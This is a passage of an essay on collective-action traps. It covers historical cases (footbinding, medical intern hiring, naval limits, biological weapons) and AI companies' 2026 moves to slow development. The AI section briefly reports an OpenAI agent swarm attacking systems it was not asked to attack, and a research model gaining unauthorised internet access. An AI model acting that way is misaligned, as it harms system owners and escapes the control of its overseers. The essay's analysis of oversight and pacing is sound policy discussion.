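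The results that depend on guilt or on reading faces are therefore the least safe to generalize, and they include most of the benefit of talking. The threshold result should generalize better, because it holds even for players who care only about their own payoff. A company that can't tell whether its next model is the dangerous one has the same reason to carry on as a student deciding whether to spend another euro on a chip.

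## What rivals did once they knew they were trapped

Historical rivals had more at stake than laboratory volunteers, and some took decades to act on what they knew. Their cases are harder to interpret, because nobody can rerun history without the pledge or the treaty. When a trap ends after people recognise it, the cause may be something else that changed at about the same time.

### Pledging not to bind girls' feet

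*Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) reports that by 1835 between half and four-fifths of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the area. A mother usually began binding when her daughter was between five and eight. She bent the four smaller toes under the sole and wrapped the foot so tightly that it could not grow normally. The binding hurt for years and made walking difficult for life.

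Mackie argues that families were trapped in a convention. Even parents who disliked footbinding bound their daughters' feet, because they believed that no respectable family would accept a bride with natural feet. Suppose a good marriage is worth 10 to a family and binding does harm equal to 2. Families meet at random to arrange marriages, and a match succeeds only if both follow the same custom. If everyone else binds, a family that binds gets 8 and one that doesn't gets 0. If everyone stopped, each family would get 10. When 40 per cent of families have stopped, binding and not binding both give an average of 4. If more than 40 per cent stop, the rest should follow quickly, but if fewer do, those who stopped do better by going back to binding.

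Some people saw the problem with footbinding long before the custom ended. China's Manchu rulers opposed it and banned it in 1665, with frightening penalties, and again in 1847, but both bans failed. In 1865 the missionary Justus Doolittle reported that some Chinese thought binding useless but felt obliged to conform to secure a proper marriage.

In 1874 missionaries in China founded a society for their converts and borrowed the pledge used by the American temperance movement, whose members promised not to drink. Parents who joined the society promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons meant that daughters with unbound feet would have men to marry. Reformers later copied the pledge outside the churches, and a Chinese society that set up its headquarters in Shanghai in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members.

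Mackie cites a survey of Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, where the share with bound feet fell from 94 per cent in 1899 to zero in 1919. Those figures presumably describe girls born around each date, since the damage to older women's feet was permanent.

In Mackie's account, the pledge and the propaganda each made the other more effective. A group of families large enough to offer its children decent matches can stop binding before everyone else does, and then benefits from each family that joins. The reformers also explained what binding did to girls and pointed out that the rest of the world managed without it. If this persuaded families in the example that the harm from binding was 6 instead of 2, the tipping point would fall from 40 per cent to 20. Mackie warns that such a campaign may change nobody's behaviour until the tipping point is reached. He thought that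 knowing one is stuck in a bad convention is necessary for escape, but not sufficient.

### Or did factories end it?

Bossen and Gates, in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), give a different explanation. They quote a woman whose mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field when she was seven, saying they were too big and no one would want her. Back home, her mother sat her down to spin thread. Neighbours brought her cotton and paid for the yarn in money or steamed bread.

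The mother's words fit Mackie's theory, but Bossen and Gates think the spinning matters more. They interviewed about 1,800 elderly women in rural China and concluded that foot-binding was a way to keep young girls sitting still at work their families needed, and that it died out when factories made that work worthless.

Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, analysed interviews with more than 7,000 women from 12 inland Chinese provinces. Women who had made goods for sale as girls had about 1.6 times the odds of having had bound feet, after allowing for county, year of birth and family wealth, though the estimate was less certain in one of the two sets of interviews. Girls who had heard of a government ban were no less likely to have bound feet than girls who hadn't. Some women took off their bindings to avoid a fine and put them back on later. Melissa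 Brown told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that one place she visited had been two days' walk from the nearest textile mill in the 1930s. People had to carry factory thread in on their backs, so spinning at home was still profitable.

Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips also report earlier research that found footbinding made no significant difference to most women's chances of marrying, or of marrying into a better-off family, though women continued to believe it did. If those findings are right, many families were not in the trap they thought they were in, and each could have stopped on its own without any pledge.

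Evidence from Taiwan, then a Japanese colony, supports both explanations. The share of adult women with bound feet fell from about 68 per cent in 1905 to 11 per cent in 1920, according to *Sweet Unbinding* (Cheng, Fan and Wu, 2021). A boom in sugarcane had created outdoor work for women, and more of them unbound their feet in townships that planted more cane. To check that cane was the cause, Cheng and colleagues used the routes of railways that carried only cane. They also found less binding among the Hoklo, the largest ethnic group, in places where more of their neighbours were Hakka, whose men did not look for brides with bound feet. We would expect this if parents considered marriage prospects when deciding whether to bind their daughters' feet. *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* (Fan and Wu, 2023) likewise finds that both marriage competition and the value of women's labour affected the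 custom in China.

In 1915 Taiwan's colonial government also banned foot-binding and made women with bound feet unbind them. Taiwan Insight's *The Rise and Fall of Chánzú* (2024) puts the share who had to unbind at about 63 per cent. The ban probably explains much of the overall fall in binding, but it covered the whole island, so it doesn't explain why townships with more cane changed more.

The economic explanation is better supported for inland villages, where Gates's respondents almost never recalled hearing any campaign against footbinding. Mackie's explanation may still be right for the coastal cities, where the societies were active and the custom ended decades earlier. It is hard to tell, because nobody surveyed those cities at the time, and the custom declined there while the societies were campaigning, mills were opening and, from 1912, a national ban was in force.

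The two explanations are also compatible, as Mackie argued when he saw an early version of Gates's findings. Suppose a girl's spinning had been worth 1.5 to her family in the example. The net loss from binding would then have been only 0.5, and nearly 48 per cent of families would have had to stop before the rest followed. Cheap factory thread would have lowered that share to 40 per cent. A campaign that failed in 1870 could therefore have succeeded in 1900 with the same arguments.

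### Testing the theory in Sudan

Mackie hoped that pledges could also help end female genital cutting, which he thought was a convention of the same kind. In 1998 he learned that villages in Senegal had invented the pledge without having heard of his article. Development agencies have since spent millions of dollars a year on programmes that build up to families publicly declaring together that they will stop.

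If families are trapped in this way, we would expect either nearly all families in a community to cut their daughters or almost none to, because any mixture would tip one way or the other. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested this prediction in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira (*Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, a manuscript of a paper that *Science* published in 2015). The footbinding example above uses the payoffs from their version of Mackie's model.

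Parents may not answer questions about cutting honestly, so the researchers looked for another sign. Families in Gezira put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut and at no other time in her childhood, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Girls are usually cut by the summer before they start school. The researchers photographed the feet of girls starting school and had doctors add a question to the routine medical examination. This gave them data on about 2,300 girls.

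One community had a rate of 100 per cent. The others had lower rates, with no gap separating communities that cut girls from communities that didn't. Families with opposite customs could still have been marrying within separate circles, so the researchers also tested the attitudes of 2,260 adults, measuring how readily they associated drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Two separate norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but there was only one. Efferson and colleagues concluded that cutting and non-cutting families often live next door to each other, and that the simple account of a collective trap cannot be correct there.

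This is a serious problem for the simple form of the theory, but it does not show that families ignore one another. In every community, some people said their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice. Mackie's basic model also treats families as alike. In Granovetter's threshold model people differ, so a mix of families that stop and families that continue can be stable. Some families might stop as soon as a few others had, and others might never stop.

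The result changes what reformers can expect from a pledge. According to a University of Zurich summary, public declarations may simply gather the families who were already inclined to stop and have little effect on families with private reasons to continue. Charles Efferson said in an article by Dewedar that the study did not test any programmes, so it can't establish whether the declarations work. It does show that reformers can misdiagnose a trap, and that a remedy designed for the wrong trap may achieve little.

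### Hiring doctors two years early

American hospitals understood their own trap much more clearly. In the early twentieth century they offered more internships, the first hospital jobs after medical school, than there were graduates to fill them. A hospital could get better interns by making its offers slightly earlier than its competitors. *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents* (Roth, 1984) describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. All the hospitals would have preferred to hire late, when they could see students' final grades, but each wanted to hire before the others.

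By 1926 three national associations of medical schools, doctors and hospitals had passed resolutions in favour of waiting to hire students until near the end of their fourth and final year. In a letter that year, the dean of Columbia's medical school wrote that the difficulty was "in persuading someone to take the lead". Presbyterian Hospital in New York would therefore delay its appointments until April, and he hoped that others would do the same. They did not, and the hospital soon gave up. By 1939 most hospitals were hiring around Christmas of the final year or earlier, and by 1944 they were hiring at the start of the third year, two years before the job began.

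The hospitals never agreed to stop hiring early. The medical schools ended the race in 1945 by agreeing not to release transcripts or letters of reference before a fixed date. The schools also disliked the disruption, and they gained nothing from early hiring, so unlike the hospitals they were not tempted to break the agreement. But the agreement had to include all the schools. When the New York schools tried it alone a year earlier, they found that hospitals in two neighbouring cities were filling all their places with other students, and they quickly abandoned the rule.

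The end of the war might have made this reform easier, but the evidence that it worked is unusually good. Resolutions had failed for two decades, but hiring moved later as soon as the schools withheld the information. Each time the schools delayed the release date over the next few years, hiring moved later too.

The competition then moved from the date of the offer to the time allowed for an answer. A student who had an offer from his third-choice hospital and was on the waiting list at his second choice wanted to delay, but the hospital that had made the offer wanted an answer before its next candidates went elsewhere. In 1945 the associations agreed that students should have ten days to decide. In 1947 a representative of the hospitals estimated that violations by hospitals ran as high as 25 per cent. By 1949 the hospitals considered even 12 hours too long, and the rules allowed them to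 file telegrams in advance for delivery at 12:01 a.m. The rules for 1950 had to forbid follow-up telephone calls.

More rules about timing could not solve this problem, because hospitals and students still had good reasons to hurry or stall. So the associations replaced the scramble with a central match, which they tested in 1950–51 and introduced the following year. Students and hospitals ranked each other, and a central office used the rankings to assign students to hospitals. Participation was voluntary, but over 95 per cent of eligible students and hospitals took part.

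The match lasted partly because students objected to the first version. Suppose a student's first choice was City Hospital and his second was County Hospital, which ranked him among its top candidates. Under the original procedure, County's places could go to students it liked less because they had ranked it first. If City turned him down, County might already be full. He and County would both have done better by ignoring the match and making a private deal.

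Under the students' proposed procedure, County in effect makes offers from the top of its list downwards. Each student keeps the best offer so far and gives it up only for a better one, so our student would hold County's offer while he waited for City. Economists call the final match stable because no student and hospital who are not matched with each other would both prefer to be. Roth recounts in *The Origins, History, and Design of the Resident Match* that several regions of Britain's National Health Service later adopted procedures much like the original American one, and that doctors and hospitals learned to get around them. Those schemes all failed, while the stable ones survived.

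The hospitals had therefore understood their problem for about twenty years before anyone stopped the race, and the central match came six years after that. Knowing this history did not protect later markets. In the 1980s and 1990s, hospitals began hiring too early for several kinds of fellowship, the more specialised posts that follow residency, and many of these markets needed their own matches.

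### Counting battleships

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning battleships they could not comfortably afford. Japan's navy took nearly a third of the government's budget. In December 1920 the American senator William Borah had proposed that the three countries agree to halve their naval building over five years. In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by listing the ships each country should scrap, beginning with 30 American ones.

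The United States, Britain and Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy in February 1922. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, none of the five could start building a new capital ship for ten years. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty also limited aircraft carriers and stopped the United States, Britain and Japan from building new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

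The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships were easy to count without them. A battleship was about 200 metres long and took several years to build, in one of a few shipyards. Legislatures voted the money, newspapers reported the launch, and foreign naval attachés watched. If one country had begun an extra ship, the others would have had time to start their own before it was finished. In the repeated game discussed earlier, such quick detection makes restraint worthwhile even for fairly impatient rivals. One extra battleship would also have changed the balance only slightly.

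The treaty limited other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, so the navies began competing to build cruisers of almost exactly that size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well, but France and Italy did not accept those limits.

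The weight of ships was harder to check than their number. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers were well over the 10,000-ton limit. In 1936 an accident forced the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* into dry dock at Gibraltar, where the British had a chance to see that it was too heavy.

Japan's withdrawal, not cheating on weight, ended the system. Many Japanese naval officers had resented the lower ratio from the start. After the London agreement, a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died of his wounds the following year. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and its leaders increasingly wanted a fleet that could keep the Americans out of East Asia. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed, behind screens that hid its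 size.

By then Japan's government preferred an arms race to the limits it was offered, so the rivals were no longer in a collective trap as defined in the first section. Better verification would have given the others an earlier warning, but it would not have kept Japan in the agreement.

The treaty's success in the 1920s may have had other causes. Voters and finance ministries were tired of military spending, and Congress might not have paid to finish the American ships. Britain and Japan had reason to fear that the United States would win an unlimited race, so they may have accepted limits mainly to avoid losing. The five countries might have built far fewer battleships even without the treaty, but they found money for cruisers, which suggests that the treaty did prevent them from building some battleships.

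### A promise nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, went further than the naval treaty by banning a whole class of weapons. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile them. The United States had already ended its own offensive programme in 1969, after a review that questioned the weapons' military value. Officials also saw that biological weapons would give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten a nuclear power.

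The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspectors would have had difficulty checking compliance anyway, because the ban depends on what the microbes are for. Countries may keep dangerous microbes for medicine and defence, and a fermenter that makes vaccine can also make a weapon.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it and then expanded its weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian pharmaceutical work. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

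In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but some respected scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and nobody outside the Soviet Union could settle the question. Vladimir Pasechnik, one of Biopreparat's directors, gave the first detailed account of it after he defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, publicly acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the convention opened for signature.

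The Soviet Union may have wanted to be the only side with biological weapons, which would make this a prisoner's dilemma. But some people in the Soviet programme thought they were matching the Americans. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe the American programme had ended. He changed his mind only after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991. Inspections might have convinced people like him much earlier, but we can't tell whether they would have changed any decisions in the Kremlin.

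Most other members seem to have kept their promise, but perhaps only because they didn't want biological weapons very much. Germs are slow and hard to aim, and can infect the attacker's own side. South Africa, a member, and Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified, ran secret programmes in the 1980s. Members later spent years negotiating a system of inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories.

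### Comparing the cases

| | Footbinding | Medical internships | Battleships | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Millions of families, in local marriage markets | Hundreds of hospitals, thousands of students | Five states | Dozens of states at first, later most of the world |
| Could others see cheating? | Usually, among neighbours | Early offers, often; pressure by telephone, less so | Extra ships, yes; extra weight, often not | Rarely |
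| Gain from cheating | Better marriage prospects, or so families believed | Better interns, until the match removed most of the gain | Small for one ship, larger for a whole fleet | Uncertain, but large in Soviet eyes |
| Enforcer | Weak in most of China, strong in Taiwan | Medical schools, which controlled the information | None | Security Council, with a Soviet veto |
| Result | Ended, at different times in different places | Solved in stages, 1945–52 | Held until Japan left in 1936 | Widely accepted, secretly broken |

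The total number of parties is a poor guide to whether they escaped the trap. Millions of families gave up footbinding, while five states could not sustain their agreement for fifteen years. But each family needed only enough other families in its own marriage market to change, so the groups that had to change together were much smaller than the total suggests.

How easily rivals could detect cheating fits the results better. The naval powers kept to the limit on battleships, which everybody could count, and cheated on the weight of cruisers, which was harder to judge. Biological weapons were the hardest to see, and the Soviet Union hid the largest violation. A large AI data centre is about as hard to hide as a battleship but, like a fermenter, it looks the same from outside whether its work is permitted or forbidden.

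The hospitals' arrangement has lasted longest and relies least on catching violators. The medical schools withheld the transcripts and references that early offers depended on, and the match then left few students and hospitals with a reason to make private deals. This was easier than it would be for states, because nobody's survival was at risk and the schools already controlled something every hospital needed. The schools' agreement would have achieved much less if hospitals had been able to judge students without those records.

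In most of these cases, people recognized the trap well before they remedied it, and the delay varied widely. Little more than a year passed between Borah's proposal and the naval treaty, while the hospitals took about twenty years to stop their race. The delay for footbinding depends on whose recognition counts, since the emperors who banned it in 1665 were not trying to marry daughters into Chinese families. It helped the naval negotiators that three governments could settle most of the matter by meeting together. Those governments were also about to spend a great deal of money, so agreeing would benefit them immediately.

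Four cases are too few to distinguish between this many explanations, and they are not a fair sample. Writers on cooperation often cite the same few famous cases, such as the Washington treaty and Kennedy's 1963 halt to atmospheric nuclear tests. A trap that people complained about for a generation and never escaped is less likely to become famous, as is a race that its participants quietly abandoned before it became expensive. Ostrom's commons raise a similar difficulty, because only systems that survived for centuries can be admired for their age.

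Somebody recognised the trap in all of these cases, so we also cannot tell from them how rivals who never noticed it would have fared. Which cases count as successes and which as failures depends on what has been discovered so far. In 1978, before the accident at Sverdlovsk, a historian could reasonably have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success.

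## What changed after AI developers agreed in 2026 that they should slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies jointly warned that the companies were in a race. In the five months or so since then, the companies have begun to talk very differently about speed and have changed some of their procedures, but there is much less evidence that they are developing AI more slowly. By comparison, American hospitals took about twenty years to end a hiring race that they all recognised.

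### Nine hours in September

Several senior leaders of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. John Schulman hoped the statement would help establish common knowledge, and he wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the US government got involved.

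Amodei published his three-step plan at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. According to Berkowitz, Elon Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but he wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m.

Altman was already moving in this direction, although the sequence looks like Granovetter's crowd, in which each person who acts makes it easier for the next to act. The day before, he had told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also published a text days before Amodei's essay accepting that development might have to slow.

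The executives were also reacting to the same news. Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, in what became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts many of the world's open AI models.) He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. Meanwhile, congressional elections were less than two months away, and legislators had begun to think that cracking down on AI would win votes.

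The events of 2026 are a poor test of the effect of common knowledge alone. The companies learned what their rivals thought at about the same time as they learned more about the danger, and either discovery could have changed their minds.

### Who did not agree

Two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that every lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and could do it alone. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said market forces were enough. If Zuckerberg and Huang are right, developers are not in a trap, because caution already benefits each company whatever the others do. Meta's chief scientist had signed a statement that said nearly the opposite, so a company may not act even when its senior staff recognise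 a trap.

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the other three layers. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

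Zuckerberg and Huang could sign because none of these layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The accord is also voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. OpenAI launched many new products the same day.

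China moved more slowly, and mostly made statements. In mid-September Berkowitz wrote that nobody there was having a similar moment. Later that month, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents. The hotline could keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but neither government would learn from it how fast the other was developing AI. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

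### Letting outsiders in

The most concrete change so far is that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Under Amodei's plan, these evaluators get offices, badges and company laptops. They check whether a company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic made its commitment in September, OpenAI followed within days, and Anthropic has since started working with evaluators.

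In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) explains why he expects such practices to spread. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". OpenAI's quick decision fits this account, but OpenAI also had to respond to a serious incident of its own. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices.

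In the second essay, Amodei also described two steps that might slow progress directly. In what he called an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new model that "advances the frontier" for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had caused the delay.

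### How much slower?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has tried to estimate what these steps achieve. Its *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed. By that definition, a new procedure counts as pacing only if it postpones the development of those AIs.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the group's median estimates for when AI will be able to do all AI research without people and when it will be able to do nearly all white-collar work.

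| Waiting period before a new model can help with research | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, Amodei's proposal for a law | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These figures assume that developers keep to the waiting period for as long as progress is rapid, and the group calls them very uncertain. Its members want a much longer slowdown, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate what Anthropic has done.

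A fixed wait matters more as research speeds up. Suppose a company takes 90 days to build each model with the help of the previous one. A 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by up to 16 per cent. If AI later shortened the cycle to 20 days, the same wait would lengthen it by up to 70 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the older model meanwhile.

Lifland estimates the effect of the six-week pretraining delay at only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic continued its other research, so it could keep improving its methods during the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because Anthropic might lose much of its lead in six weeks without much change in when somebody builds a dangerous model.

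A reader replying to StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, pointed out that besides delaying pretraining, Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Lifland's figure for the pretraining delay does not include this further sacrifice.

These estimates are far below the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. In September he wrote that gaining this much time before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He also wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which in November he estimated was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By his figures, American companies would struggle to gain the time he wants unless their lead grew or China slowed down too. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which makes an international agreement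 even more necessary.

Meanwhile, research has been speeding up. METR, which Amodei suggested as an embedded evaluator, examined internal data from Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. At that rate, a year's progress takes six months, and even a six-week halt to all progress would offset less than a quarter of the time saved.

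METR's finding doesn't show that Anthropic's new measures failed, because METR made its assessment before Amodei announced them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, but these releases are weak evidence too, because the companies may have done much of the work on them before September. Altman had also said that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". This is very hard to test because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone.

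### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI paused some of its training twice. In August it announced a two-week pause after the Hugging Face hack, according to Kahn (2026), the AI editor of *Fortune*. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

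The pauses provide little evidence about whether shared recognition of a race helps its participants escape it. The second pause began eight days after Altman endorsed pacing, but OpenAI gave a different reason for it, and no known agreement tied either pause to what a rival was doing. A company that stops to repair its own containment is responding to what it has learned about a danger, and it might have done the same if it had no competitors.

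### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional commitment would be better evidence. OpenAI made an unusual one in its 2018 charter. It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter let OpenAI judge whether a rival met those conditions, and OpenAI has kept competing.

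In later safety policies, companies mostly mention rivals to explain when they may relax their own precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures in its February 2025 framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

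Anthropic moved in the same direction in February 2026, when its revised Responsible Scaling Policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. *Time* reported that Anthropic now promised to delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Companies revise these documents often, and OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026.

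These clauses make sense in an assurance game. A rival that believes them has a reason to stay careful, since its carelessness could release everyone else. But each company decides for itself whether a rival has been careless, and benefits from deciding that one has. If one company relaxes its safeguards by mistake, the others may follow.

None of these policies makes the opposite promise, that a company will slow its research by a stated amount if named rivals slow theirs. With such a promise, rivals would know exactly what they would get in return for their own restraint. It would also raise legal concerns for the companies.

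### Is it legal to slow down together?

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain competition, so a secret deal between AI companies to postpone better products would be an obvious target. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

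The reception was hostile. On 15 September, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Within another week, somebody had filed a lawsuit claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

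Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the society could not justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers are now making a similar argument.

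In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether companies that coordinate for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption. Several thought courts could already separate real safety cooperation from disguised collusion by weighing an agreement's effects on competition. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. The most common suggestion was guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan.

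The law therefore leaves the companies more room than their request for a broad exemption might suggest, but it discourages the most helpful kind of talk. A vague statement that everyone should slow down is fairly safe, but rivals learn little from it. They would learn much more from a company's precise offer to slow down if they do too, though such an offer would also make an illegal agreement easier to prove. A law that set the pace for every company would avoid this problem because the companies would be obeying it instead of making a deal. That is one reason to take seriously the legislation Amodei outlined in November, which would include limits on pace.

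Antitrust law does not stop a company from slowing down by itself. Anthropic needed nobody's permission for its 14-day wait.

### Money, latecomers and China

Investors are another obstacle, though so far they have not punished the companies for talking about caution. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks when Amodei published his second essay. They rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Shareholders may have approved of the delay, thought it too small to matter, or been reacting to something else.

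Altman said he would keep OpenAI private until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu reports that the company was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Private investors expect a return too, and a valuation that high is hard to justify unless OpenAI keeps improving its products.

A company that is behind has less reason to want everyone to slow down, because a slowdown may keep it behind. The best public models in late 2026 came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while Meta was behind. That may help explain Zuckerberg's position, though Musk's company was also behind and he supported Amodei. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but insisted that a handful of companies must not control it. Latecomers could reasonably ask who would set the pace and whether they would be allowed to catch up.

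Verification becomes harder as the group grows. An evaluator working inside Anthropic could check whether its researchers are using a new model before the 14 days are over, which outsiders could not see. The accord calls for outside auditors to check safety controls, but it doesn't call for companies to report how fast they are progressing. No American evaluator works inside a Chinese laboratory, where hidden progress could undermine pacing, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

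### Was it a ruse?

On the evening of 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that they were only trying to influence the election or achieve "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to suit themselves. Opponents of big technology companies were suspicious too. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

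The suspicion is reasonable, because a leading company can gain from a slowdown that protects its lead, and it can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a small rival can. Schelling's warning about conspirators organising a monopoly applies here. Berkowitz also suggests that the companies may have put safety first in public to avoid a harsher crackdown, such as the pause Senator Bernie Sanders wanted.

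However, some of Anthropic's requests would be odd for a company that only wanted protection. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than federal ones. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every regulation. Companies trying to capture their regulators usually ask for one lenient national standard and protection from lawsuits.

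Anthropic also partly took up Sacks's dare eleven weeks later, by delaying its own training and adopting a 14-day waiting period. Neither was much of a sacrifice by Lifland's estimates, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. But a purely cynical company could have done nothing. Opponents of a slowdown have interests too, since Nvidia sells the chips that a faster race would need. And motives matter less if outsiders can check that a company has slowed down, even if it did so for selfish reasons.

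### What five months can show

The leading developers did not quickly stop racing after they agreed in public that they should slow down, but five months is too short to show that they never will. The naval powers took more than a year to agree on their treaty. Companies planned much of the AI they released in the autumn of 2026 before their leaders said anything about pacing.

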